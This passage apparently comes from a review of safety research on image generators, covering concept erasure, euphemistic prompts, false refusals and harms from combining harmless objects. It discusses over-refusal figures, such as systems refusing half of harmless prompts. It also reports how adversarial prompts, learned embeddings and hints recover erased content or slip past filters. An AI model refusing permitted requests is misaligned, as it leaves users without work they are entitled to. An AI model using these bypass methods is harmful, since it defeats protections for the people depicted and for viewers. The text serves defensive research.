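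Shi and colleagues also call the main results exploratory. They ran each audit in two ways and reported the stronger result, and they had already looked at some of the test scenes when they made their choices. For cats erased with UCE, the original audit found recovery in 76% of images. In a fresh test with everything fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with none for the random signal. The effect is real, but the 48% to 77% for nudity may well be too high.

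A detector can also misidentify a texture as an object, and some of the "recovered" cats were only patches of fur. Three people judged a sample of the cat images, and 10 of 20 showed a recognizable cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 controls.

The low recovery rates for styles are weak evidence that erasure works better on them. Shi and colleagues also added the average difference in the original model's internal activity with and without the concept, using all of that activity instead of selected features. This recovered the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, which the selected features had mostly failed to recover. A style may be spread over more of the network than an object such as a cat.

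### Newer defences and their costs

Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to erasing a single word. They found that after ESD erased "nudity", the model's response to that word and a near-synonym changed a lot, but its response to more loosely related words hardly changed. During training, their method, AEGIS, looks for an embedding near the centre of the whole group of meanings and pushes the model away from it. AEGIS also limits how far the weights can drift when erasing one concept conflicts with preserving others, so it needs no separate collection of harmless prompts.

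They tested it on nudity with three attacks, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell. The attacks succeeded 12.1%, 8.5% and 3.5% of the time, compared with 45.8%, 14.1% and 7.0% against STEREO. Picture quality fell only slightly. FID, where lower is better, rose from 16.7 for the original model to 17.4, while STEREO's was 18.3. SalUn, the most robust of the older methods, had an FID of 33.6, so its pictures were much worse.

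*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that most erasure methods change only how the model responds to certain text. The model can also generate images without text, and may still produce the concept that way. The paper's method trains on pairs of pictures, one with the concept and an edited copy without it. For Van Gogh's style, the copy shows the same scene rendered realistically.

Adding noise ε to the compressed original picture z_src gives z_t = α_t z_src + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the mix of picture and noise. If the network estimates the noise as ε̂, it is in effect heading for the clean picture (z_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t. Xiang and colleagues want it to head for the edited copy z_ref instead. Setting the two equal and solving for the noise gives the estimate the network should learn:

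$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_\text{ref}}{\sigma_t}$$

The network learns to give this answer whether the prompt is the picture's caption or empty. Another term keeps its response to the edited copies unchanged.

Xiang and colleagues give strong evidence for training on empty prompts when erasing a concept. They tested models with TINA+, a probe that tries to recover a concept without any text. It recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of attempts when they trained on captions alone, but in 2% when they trained on empty prompts alone. On nudity, TINA+ succeeded 42.4% of the time with the original model, 41.5% with UCE, 44.9% with AdvUnlearn, 47.5% with STEREO and 0% with VisualErase. The UCE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO models were no safer than the original against this probe.

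Across seven attacks, the highest success rate against VisualErase was 0% for Van Gogh's style, 8% for Taylor Swift's face and 0.1% for nudity. The 8% were false alarms, since none of those pictures looked like Swift. For the nudity model, FID rose from 14.0 to 15.5, slightly better than STEREO's 15.7. Its pictures matched their captions as well as before. Training the Van Gogh model took 14 minutes, about half as long as STEREO took. But a developer has to collect and edit pictures for each concept, 109 pairs for nudity and 1,000 for the style. The nudity model also sometimes left a blurred patch where the forbidden content would have been.

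These are the best published results, but they cover only one style, one celebrity and one kind of unsafe content. The zero for TINA+ is also less surprising than it looks, because the same group developed the probe and trained the model for just that condition. FID on ordinary captions would barely change if erasure damaged a neighbouring concept, such as another painter's style.

The tests of AEGIS and VisualErase also gave very different results for AdvUnlearn. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, Li and colleagues measured a failure rate of 64.8% on nudity, while Xiang and colleagues measured 0.7%. Li and colleagues had every method edit the denoising network, so they may have tested a weaker version of AdvUnlearn. They also used prompts that succeeded every time on the original model, whereas the original model's failure rate in Xiang and colleagues' study was 39.8%. The headline numbers for AEGIS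 and VisualErase are therefore not directly comparable.

Nearly all of this work uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. Xiahou and colleagues found that several older methods, including ESD, were much less effective on SDXL-Turbo, perhaps because it generates an image in one to four steps instead of dozens. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to locate a concept in one cross-attention block and retrains only that block. On SDXL-Turbo, its forgetting rate was on average 36 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's.

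### Is suppression enough for a hosted model?

Many of these probes need access that users of a hosted service don't have. These users can't fit an embedding to the model's weights, change its internal signals or give it a partly denoised input. A developer could fairly argue that what remains in the weights doesn't matter if no prompt users can type produces the concept. Xiahou and colleagues treat hosted services and published weights as separate threats for the same reason.

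In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran the same kinds of test with and without access to the erased model, so their results can help check this reply. Without access, the attacker prepares the input on the original public model. They erased ten everyday categories, such as cats and trucks, with ESD, UCE and Receler, which uses adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased object.

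| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Starting noise from the original model, no prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Starting noise from the erased model, no prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

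With a plain prompt, the unedited model drew the object 96.1% of the time, so all three methods helped a great deal. Learned embeddings were far less effective without access to the erased model, which supports the developer's reply. However, the adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell, which needs only a text encoder, more than doubled ESD's failure rate. Suppressing the object under plain prompts is therefore not a high enough standard for a hosted model. Receler's rate didn't rise, which suggests that adversarial training is worthwhile when the threat is a typed prompt.

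The last two rows of the table matter if a service also lets users upload pictures for editing. For these rows, the researchers worked backwards from a picture of the object to starting noise that would reproduce it. The high rates partly reflect copying, because the noise already encodes the whole picture. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture and gets it back has gained little. The danger is greater when the edit makes something new, such as a degrading picture of a real person. Weng and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. It finds the part of the picture linked to the erased concept and overwrites it with fresh noise during generation. In the hardest test, it cut ESD's rate from 92.9% to 35.1%.

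A hosted service can combine erasure with an image classifier. Suppose the classifier checks every picture, has a recall of 80%, and is equally likely to miss a forbidden picture whichever model generated it. Under adversarial prompts, the unedited model generated the object 95.0% of the time, so 19% of attempts would get through. With UCE, about 7% would. Even shallow erasure is therefore useful alongside a classifier, and a developer may prefer it to a method like STEREO, which in Lu and colleagues' tests made the model much worse at generating everything else. Erasure helps much less with harmful combinations of harmless things, because the developer wants the model to still be able to generate each part.

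The reply fails for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has all the access that these probes assume. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a little further training restored erased behaviour. Erasure still stops people who type a forbidden request into a downloaded model and try nothing else. But a developer who publishes the weights should assume that a determined user can recover most of what UCE or ESD has suppressed. Independent researchers have not yet tested VisualErase.

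## Euphemistic prompts that hint without naming

Erased concepts often come back when a prompt describes them without naming them, and prompt filters have much the same weakness. A euphemistic prompt hints at a forbidden image in fluent language. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for an iconic iron lattice tower in France, and it drew the Eiffel Tower. If a service banned pictures of the Eiffel Tower, that prompt would be euphemistic.

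Euphemisms are easier for people to recognize than adversarial strings, though often harder for simple programs. Anyone who knows Paris can work out that a prompt hinting at its best-known tower means the Eiffel Tower. An adversarial string could produce the same picture but might look like nonsense to a person.

Some innocent prompts resemble euphemisms. "A crane by the river" could mean a bird or a machine, and the user may not have noticed the ambiguity. Figurative language also has a meaning other than its literal one, but that meaning is allowed. Someone who asks for "a singer bringing the house down" wants a cheering audience, even if the generator draws a collapsed building.

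### Why word lists and odd-text detectors miss hints

A keyword list can't match a name that isn't in the prompt. The developer could add "iron", "lattice" and "France" to the list, but it would then block prompts for railway bridges and French cafés and still miss descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that use other words.

Filters that flag improbable text, measured as high perplexity, do no better, because a good hint is ordinary prose. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the perplexity of five older sets of unsafe prompts and found averages from 1,891 to 3,143. Two of those sets came from users of the gallery Lexica, where people often type strings of style keywords. The paper's own prompts, which language models had rewritten as clear sentences, averaged 86. A perplexity filter would probably block many ordinary keyword-style prompts before it caught a well-written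 hint.

T2I-RiskyPrompt contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, which the researchers based on the policies of seven companies. It covers copyright and political content as well as violence and nudity. Each prompt has category labels and a "risk reason", which describes the visible elements that make its pictures unsafe. People wrote these descriptions after looking at the pictures and discarded prompts that hadn't produced the intended content.

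The researchers used the prompts to test filters on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They made two pictures per prompt and counted a failure if at least one unsafe picture got through. The failure rate was 79.0% with no filter, 66.2% with LAION's image detector, 51.0% with Q16, 17.0% with a text classifier and 11.9% with a keyword list. All four filters together reduced it to 8.9%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are easier to identify in prompts than in pictures, but their test was bound to favour prompt filters. The keyword list came from the dataset's own most frequent words, plus every politician, logo and cartoon character in it. The rewriting instructions also asked for prompts that emphasised the unsafe category and avoided symbolic descriptions, so the prompts were plain requests rather than hints. The filter test included no harmless prompts, so it could not measure false alarms.

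The researchers then disguised the prompts using five published attack methods. One method, which used made-up words, often got past the keyword list but did worst against the text classifier, which could still detect the meaning. Methods that used a language model to write metaphors and associations did much better against the classifier. A filter's success against made-up words is therefore a poor guide to how well it will catch hints.

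### An early test of hints

Yang, Lin and colleagues built ImplicitBench, an early benchmark for what they called implicit prompts. It contains about 200 descriptions of symbols such as landmarks, foods and logos, about 300 descriptions of celebrities, and more than 2,000 prompts that might lead to unsafe images. They ran the prompts on Midjourney, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, making four images per prompt.

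Hints at symbols worked 82% to 89% of the time, most often with DALL-E 3. Hints at logos worked only 36% to 61% of the time. For celebrities, a face-recognition program compared the generated images with real photographs. The generators produced a likeness more often when the person was more famous, though the two DALL-E models tended to invent people who fitted only part of the description.

For the third kind, a picture counted as flagged if either of two classifiers flagged it. The flagged share was 30% to 33% for Stable Diffusion, 27.4% for Midjourney, 17.8% for DALL-E 3 and 13.3% for DALL-E 2. The paper nonetheless describes Midjourney as safer than the DALL-E models.

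These figures are weak evidence about euphemisms. The researchers searched Lexica for four unsafe categories and removed every prompt that contained a listed keyword, but they didn't establish that the users who wrote the remaining prompts were hinting at anything. Some may have wanted nothing forbidden, and others may have used a blunt word that wasn't on the list. The test shows that a keyword list misses many risky prompts, but not how many of those were euphemistic.

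### Innocent-looking prompts found by volunteers

In *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), volunteers looked for prompts that seemed safe but produced unsafe pictures. Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried the competition's website and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt-picture pairs. The site showed them up to 12 pictures at a time from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Five trained raters judged each pair, and the volunteer earned points for every rater who called the prompt safe and the picture unsafe.

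The volunteers reported no particular trick for half of the submissions. Some of the failures could easily happen to an innocent user. Image generators often ignore negation, for example, so a request for a room with no elephant may well produce an elephant.

Quaye and colleagues compared the raters' majority judgments with those of Google's safety classifiers, five for text and seven for images.

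| | Both said safe | Only raters said unsafe | Only classifiers said unsafe | Both said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 43.9% | 32.8% | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| Pictures | 25.7% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 60.6% |

If the raters were right, the text classifiers had a recall of 31% (14.8 / 47.6), compared with 86% for the image classifiers. The text classifiers missed the most when a prompt used coded language or described something harmless that looks like something forbidden.

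The researchers think people noticed context that the classifiers missed. That is plausible, but the raters judged the prompt and the picture in the same task, whereas a prompt filter has to decide before there is a picture. A nasty picture may have made its prompt look worse to the raters.

In another 657 pairs, both the raters and the classifiers considered the prompt safe, yet the raters called 64.1% of the pictures unsafe. Only a check on the picture could have stopped those unsafe pictures. Volunteers submitted a prompt only after finding a picture they considered harmful, so 64.1% is not the rate at which innocent prompts in general produce unsafe pictures.

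Volunteers reported stereotypes or bias in the pictures for 407 submissions, but three or more raters agreed with them in only 3 cases.

### Does better understanding make hints work?

A generator must interpret a hint correctly to illustrate its meaning. Leng and colleagues, in a paper at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, used this to explain why multimodal models produced more unsafe pictures than diffusion models in their tests. They made ten pictures per prompt with each of seven generators, 82,880 in all.

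Before choosing a classifier, they had two people label 400 of the pictures. OpenAI's moderation service matched the human labels 89.2% of the time, MultiHeaded 73.5% and Stable Diffusion's built-in filter 59.0%. They used the moderation service for the main results and repeated the analysis with MultiHeaded.

The two detectors ranked the models differently on the long, descriptive prompts. The moderation service rated all five multimodal models as less safe than both diffusion models. MultiHeaded also rated the multimodal models as less safe on average, but it flagged 31.3% of the pictures from Janus, a multimodal model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared with 38.3% and 33.7% of those from the diffusion models. Leng and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent, which is true of the averages but not of every model.

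The diffusion models' garbled pictures seem to reflect a poor understanding of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the unsafe words in 50 difficult prompts with harmless ones, the two models still garbled 75.5% and 66.5% of their pictures, compared with 80% and 66% before, so the unsafe words were not the cause. After they translated the long prompts into Chinese, the diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures. Janus Pro, a larger version of Janus, still produced them 19.7% of the time, down from 61.3% in English.

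A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap garbling could explain. The 50 difficult prompts came from a set of 500 based on posts from 4chan. On the full set, with an extra image filter switched on, 2.7% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, compared with 14.7% for Janus. If 80% of Stable Diffusion's pictures were garbled and therefore safe, the rate among the readable ones was

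$$\frac{0.027}{1-0.80} = 0.135$$

or 13.5%, close to Janus's rate. The same calculation for the faster Turbo version gives only about 4%. The researchers picked the 50 prompts partly for their complex language, so garbling was probably less common across the full set and would then explain less of the gap.

T2I-RiskyPrompt also suggests that skill at following prompts matters more than the type of generator. Janus Pro produced unsafe pictures for 88.8% of the paper's clearly worded prompts, while the diffusion models ranged from 77.4% to 92.3%. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rate, but its figure is inflated because the researchers had used that model to select the prompts. HiDream, a recent diffusion model not used in the selection, still reached 90.3%.

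A model that can understand a hint might also recognize it as a forbidden request and refuse. Leng and colleagues couldn't test this on complete services because they had disabled the external safeguards. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 offer some support, since the model's thinking mode produced far fewer unsafe pictures than its ordinary mode.

A model that can draw something can't necessarily refuse requests for it. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested this with pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They trained Janus Pro to draw feet in response to a rare phrase that only vaguely suggests them, then trained it to refuse requests for feet. The model refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase.

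The researchers had taught the model the rare phrase only as a cue for drawing, so it had little chance to learn what the phrase meant in text. A large model would probably have read about any euphemism that people discuss online. The experiment shows that refusal training doesn't automatically extend to every expression for the same thing, but the 24% figure doesn't estimate how often commercial systems refuse hints.

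Aerni and colleagues found a similar gap in ChatGPT with GPT-5. When it reproduced nine famous film posters, it got about 6% of the details they checked wrong, compared with 45% when it described the same posters from memory.

### Checking what the picture would show

A filter can check the meaning of a prompt instead of its words. In the simplest version, a language model describes the picture the prompt would produce and then compares the description with the written policy. If the service bans pictures of the Eiffel Tower, the model should restate the tower prompt as "the Eiffel Tower" and block it. GuardT2I also restates prompts, but it does so by decoding the embedding rather than relying on a language model's general knowledge.

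People often call this detecting intent, but "intent" can mean either the picture the user wants or the reason they want it. A language model can often infer the picture but has much less evidence of the reason. A policy based on the picture's content is therefore easier to enforce than one based on the user's motive.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) gives instructions for a filter of this kind, aimed at prompts meant to put forbidden writing into a picture. The language model must consider what the writing would say, briefly explain the underlying intent and return a verdict. It must also allow ordinary requests, such as a shop sign that reads "Open".

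A restated prompt can leave out the harmful content of the original. When Leng and colleagues asked three multimodal models to rephrase long prompts, average toxicity fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had suspected that such models produce more unsafe pictures because they make prompts more toxic while expanding them. A filter that checked only the softened version might approve a prompt that the generator would then illustrate in full, so it would be safer to check the original as well.

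The generator may also draw something that the language model didn't predict. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) deals with this by giving a model both the prompt and the resulting picture. If the picture is unsafe, the model rewrites the prompt while trying to preserve the user's idea. The instructions used to create the model's training data call for "zero tolerance for questionable content", which could easily lead to unnecessary changes.

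A specific description of what to look for can help a model recognize many more unsafe pictures. Zhang and colleagues gave a small vision-language model only the definition of each unsafe category, and it recognized 71.0% of unsafe pictures. It recognized 91.8% when they instead gave it the risk reason for each prompt, a note that people had written after seeing what the prompt produced. An automatic restatement of the prompt would be less reliable than these notes. The test also used only unsafe pictures, so it could not measure false alarms, and the more specific instructions may also have changed how often those occur.

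In Liu and colleagues' tests of Latent Guard, a language model handled synonyms much better than a keyword list did, the clearest gain for prompts alone. But synonyms are easier to recognize than elaborate hints, and the language model judged the prompts without restating them first.

### False refusals

A painter may want a picture of a martyrdom, a nurse one of an infected wound, and a historian one of a village during a famine. A filter that correctly infers the picture each prompt implies could still refuse all three, because the same pictures might break the rules in another setting. If the filter also tries to infer the user's motive, it may flag users who mean no harm.

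*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured false refusals with 1,800 harmless prompts that look risky, such as video-game scenes involving crime, and compared these with 1,785 harmful prompts on the same subjects. The last column counts a result as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three vision-language models judged the picture harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe result for harmful prompts |
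|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer version | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

The developer version of DALL-E 3 had the best balance, beating Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both kinds of prompt. Cheng and colleagues credit its prompt filter, which uses a language model, but the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect because the systems also differ in their generators, image filters and policies. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT was safer but refused more than half of the harmless prompts, perhaps because OpenAI applied a stricter policy there.

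These rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience because the researchers kept only harmless prompts that another model, Meta's Chameleon, tended to refuse. They also left out prompts that hide a harmful request, so the rates don't measure how well any of these systems handles euphemisms.

Even the best of these balances could be hard on innocent users. Suppose that one in ten risky-looking prompts is actually harmful. At the rates for the developer version of DALL-E 3, the share of refusals that would be correct is

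$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.572}{0.1 \times 0.572 + 0.9 \times 0.185} \approx 0.26$$

so about three in four refusals would be mistakes.

Some systems seem to have reacted to a prompt's words more than its meaning. ChatGPT refused 74% of harmless prompts about illegal activities and 67% of harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. In one pair of prompts, the systems refused a video-game scene about drug smuggling but accepted a realistic scene of the same crime.

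Rewriting harmless prompts in milder language reduced refusals. ChatGPT's refusal rate for illegal activities fell from 74% to 3%. But only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so a user would often have got a picture of something else.

Yang, Lin and colleagues suggested that a filter could ask for more context when a prompt is unclear. They didn't test the idea, and a user with bad intentions could lie. Still, a question would let the nurse explain, and it could settle a simple ambiguity without a refusal.

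Current image generators differ widely in how often they refuse requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes unrelated to the 2024 benchmark of nearly the same name, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of all requests and 44.0% of those about race. The refused prompts included neutral ones, such as a request to show the social environment for women in Bangladesh. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for only 0.3% of requests, so a modern generator doesn't have to refuse such subjects often. A low refusal rate on this test doesn't show that a model can tell a harmless request from a disguised one, since a system that accepted everything would have an even lower rate.

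## Images whose harm comes from combining harmless parts

Even when a filter correctly predicts what image a prompt will produce, it still has to recognize that the image breaks the policy. This is hardest with compositional harm, because a checker can identify every object in the image and still miss what they imply together. For example, a syringe and a heap of white powder are each harmless alone, but a picture of them side by side suggests drug use.

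Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, define this kind of harm formally. Let F(x) equal 1 if x is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and let G be the image generator. Two concepts v₁ and v₂ form a harmful combination when

$$F(v_1) = 1, \qquad F(v_2) = 1, \qquad F(G(v_1 \oplus v_2)) = 0$$

where v₁ ⊕ v₂ is a request for both in one picture. The definition also covers three or more concepts, though the study mostly tests pairs. A picture counts only if both concepts are visible in it and it conveys the unsafe meaning. If the generator leaves out the powder, it hasn't produced the harmful combination, even if the picture is offensive for some other reason.

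The definition assumes F, an ideal judgment that matches both platform policies and human opinion, but these can disagree. One of the paper's pairs is a Buddha statue and a wine bottle. Many Buddhists avoid alcohol and might find the picture insulting, while a diner in Berlin could see the same arrangement on a restaurant shelf and see nothing wrong with it. The policy therefore has to specify whose reaction counts. The pair may well meet the definition if the policy forbids whatever members of a religion find insulting, but probably doesn't if it forbids only what most users find insulting.

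### The TwoHamsters benchmark

Zhang and colleagues named their benchmark TwoHamsters because hamsters are solitary animals that fight when forced to live together. To find pairs of harmless concepts that might offend when combined, they had a language model play people of different faiths, races, ages, genders and occupations and suggest combinations. Experts then kept 51 pairs. The researchers used role-playing to make up for their own cultural blind spots, but it is a poor substitute for asking people from those groups.

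Another language model wrote about 100,000 candidate prompts. The researchers removed near-duplicates, made a picture from each remaining prompt with the image generator FLUX.1, and dropped the prompts whose pictures didn't match the intended concepts. Three experts checked the rest, leaving 5,851 prompts for combinations and 11,702 for single concepts. The experts' agreement was 0.73 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa that is more reliable when one label is much more common than the other.

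The researchers ran these prompts through ten text-to-image models. They also tested three systems that accept pictures as input, including OpenAI's GPT-image-2, on a smaller set of 510 cases. The table shows results for text prompts.

| Generator | Both concepts appeared | Harmful when both appeared | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 85.3% | 41.5% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 93.2% | 71.6% |
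| GPT-image-2 | 87.8% | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |

The last column is the product of the other two. From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.1, the first factor doubles, while the second rises by only about a sixth. Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safer mainly because it often fails to draw both things. This kind of harm therefore becomes more common as models follow prompts better, unless something else prevents it.

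FLUX.1's score was near-perfect partly because the researchers had kept only prompts that FLUX.1 illustrated well. The middle column also depends on a classifier they built for this benchmark. If the classifier learned to treat any picture of a listed pair as harmful, it would wrongly count a picture of a nurse holding a syringe beside a bowl of flour as harmful.

Some of the pairs are also doubtful violations. They include a city with garbage, a meteor with the Earth, and a student with a worn-out backpack (labeled harassment). Many services would allow all three. A filter that passes them may be correctly enforcing a narrower policy, so the benchmark probably overstates how badly filters fail.

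Users can also make a harmful image by combining safe pictures. When the researchers asked GPT-image-2 to merge two safe pictures, the result was harmful 66.8% of the time. When they asked it to add one concept to a picture of the other, the rate was 30.1%, largely because both concepts appeared in only 41.2% of the edited pictures.

### What the filters caught

Zhang and colleagues tested eight filters on FLUX.1's harmful combinations and a much smaller number of harmless pictures. About 92% of the test set was harmful, so even a careless filter would have high precision. The false-alarm rate f is more informative. The paper doesn't report it, but it follows from the recall r, the precision P and the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, which was about 11.7:

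$$f = r \times 11.7 \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

For the text classifier, which had a recall of 0.831 and a precision of 0.965, this gives about 0.35.

| Filter | What it checks | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier and Q16 together | Prompt and picture | 92.1% | 35% |
| Text classifier (NSFW-T) | Prompt | 83.1% | 35% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.9% | 1% |
| LlavaGuard | Picture | 46.9% | 1% |
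| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.7% | 1% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.5% | 1% |
| NSFW image detector | Picture | 0.6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | Picture | 0% | 0% |

The built-in filter flagged nothing, which is unsurprising because it looks for sexual content. PerspectiveVision's result is more worrying because it had done well on UnsafeBench, where much of the harm is visible in the picture.

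Surprisingly, a text classifier did best on prompts that supposedly contain nothing objectionable. One likely reason is that the researchers told the language model to convey the risk through how the two concepts interact, so a prompt may hint at the harm as well as name two objects. The classifier also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. If one request in a hundred asked for a harmful combination, only about 2% of the requests it blocked would be harmful.

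### Why CLIP places the combinations among harmless pictures

When Zhang and colleagues plotted CLIP's image embeddings, the harmful combinations lay near or between the clusters formed by their two parts. The combined images were also close to text naming the parts, but not necessarily to text naming the harm. This fits CLIP's training on captions, since a caption for the syringe picture would probably mention a syringe and powder, whether or not it mentioned drugs.

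A simple classifier has trouble with a picture in that position. Suppose the embedding **v** of the combined picture is a weighted average of the embeddings **a** and **b** of the separate parts, with weights λ and 1 − λ. A linear probe, which flags a picture when its score s is above zero, then gives

$$s(\mathbf{v}) = \lambda\, s(\mathbf{a}) + (1-\lambda)\, s(\mathbf{b})$$

If the probe passes both parts, both scores on the right are at most zero, so the combination's score is too, and the probe passes it as well. A developer who lowered the threshold until the probe caught the syringe with the powder would also block pictures of syringes alone or of flour alone.

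Real embeddings are not exact averages, and a two-dimensional plot of a space with hundreds of dimensions distorts distances. CLIP's embeddings must contain some trace of the combination, because MultiHeaded, which uses them, improved a great deal once the researchers trained it on such pictures.

### Missing examples or changing meanings?

That improvement raises the possibility that filters miss these pictures simply because they haven't seen enough examples. If so, training a classifier on some harmful pairs should help it detect others, and its labels should still match people's on a new dataset.

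Alternatively, the harm may depend on social meanings that aren't visible in the pictures. In that case, a classifier would do well on the pairs in its training data and worse on others, and it would become less accurate over time even if the pictures stayed the same. For example, an umbrella in a Hong Kong street acquired a political meaning in 2014 that no classifier trained in 2013 could have learned.

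Zhang and colleagues trained MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision on half of the benchmark in two ways. In the first, they tested the models on different prompts for the same pairs, and in the second, only on pairs that were absent from the training data.

| Recall | Before training | Known pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.5% | 90.6% | 68.3% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.7% | 84.9% | 69.9% |

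Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the gain carried over to new pairs, which is good evidence that missing examples explain much of the failure. But MultiHeaded achieved some of this recall by flagging more pictures overall. Its F1 scores imply a precision of about 68% on known pairs and only 50% on new ones.

The paper's first version, from April 2026, gives evidence for the other explanation. A classifier trained on the benchmark scored 99.49% on it, largely by recognizing pairs it already knew. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83 on TwoHamsters but only 0.49 on another dataset. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in the ratings that its scores accounted for, about 69% on TwoHamsters and 24% on the other dataset.

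This drop fits the idea that harm depends on shifting meanings, but it could also come from the new dataset's different prompts and visual style. The CLIP probes trained on UnsafeBench also did worse on pictures from other sources. The study doesn't separate these effects. Asking people in several countries to rate the same pictures, and repeating the ratings two years later, would test the role of social meaning more directly.

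Both explanations are probably partly right. More examples would help current filters a lot, but nobody can collect examples of an association that doesn't exist yet. A developer who relies on training data will have to keep updating it.

### Erasing a pair

A developer could instead use concept erasure to stop the generator from drawing the combination, but it must still be able to draw each part. Changing the generator's response to a prompt for a syringe and white powder is likely to change its response to "syringe" alone, because both prompts contain that word.

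Zhang and colleagues applied nine methods to SDXL for the ten pairs with the most prompts. Two of the methods, a negative prompt and a system prompt, only give the model extra instructions. The table shows the unedited model and five of the other seven methods.

| Method | Harmful combination produced | Both concepts appeared | Single concepts drawn | Unrelated pairs drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
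| Unedited SDXL | 77.3% | 81.3% | 95.9% | 88.5% |
| RECE | 67.6% | 71.5% | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| COGFD | 62.4% | 69.6% | 95.4% | 74.5% |
| UCE | 61.4% | 65.7% | 93.1% | 70.2% |
| ESD | 60.1% | 66.9% | 93.3% | 71.9% |
| KSCU | 55.4% | 61.0% | 91.3% | 71.4% |

Even the strongest method, KSCU, allowed the harmful combination more than half the time. It worked mainly by making the model less likely to draw both harmless parts. When both did appear, the picture was harmful 86.9% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the unedited model.

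RECE did more damage to other concepts than KSCU did, according to the paper's figures, although its text describes KSCU as the most damaging. RECE lowered the success rate for single concepts by 9.4 percentage points and the rate for unrelated pairs by 21.5, while preventing fewer harmful combinations.

Trying to suppress a harmful combination doesn't always damage its harmless parts. COGFD, which comes from earlier work on harmful combinations, left single concepts almost untouched, but it removed only about a fifth of the harmful pictures and made the model worse at drawing unrelated pairs. If a developer used it to try to suppress a picture of drug use, a user who wanted a dog on a skateboard might get only the dog. Most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so methods made for newer models might do better.

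### Storing the combination as a relation

*TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and records harmful combinations separately in a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relations between them. The graph includes 31 patterns, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as a religious group shown with weapons. The researchers wrote seven from stereotypes documented in studies of hate speech and extracted the other 24 from collections of hateful text.

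When a prompt matches a pattern, TIDIER replaces the whole phrase with a harmless one that keeps the person's identity. It ignores identity on its own, so a request for a Muslim architect goes through unchanged. It also checks the unfinished picture during generation by comparing its embedding **v** with harmful reference embeddings **μ**_c and safe ones **ν**_s:

$$m = \max_c\, \mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_c \;-\; \max_s\, \mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\nu}_s$$

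If the margin m is too high, the program goes back to an earlier step and continues with a repaired prompt.

People can add a pattern without retraining the generator, which helps when a harm's meaning changes. They can also see which pattern caused an edit. However, 31 patterns cover very little of what people might combine. The system looks for new patterns by collecting unfamiliar prompts and pictures that an outside classifier flags as harmful. People then review the candidates. That classifier could easily miss a combination whose parts all look harmless, and then no reviewer would see it.

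Kaippilly Mana and colleagues report that TIDIER reduced the toxicity of images by up to 64% on 1,000 test prompts, 400 of them implicit or compositional. They measured toxicity with LlavaGuard, which missed more than half of the harmful combinations in the TwoHamsters test. Three other classifiers ranked the methods in nearly the same order, but two of them, Q16 and MultiHeaded, also missed many harmful combinations. The 64% figure also includes results from openly harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how well TIDIER handles combinations.

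### Words inside pictures

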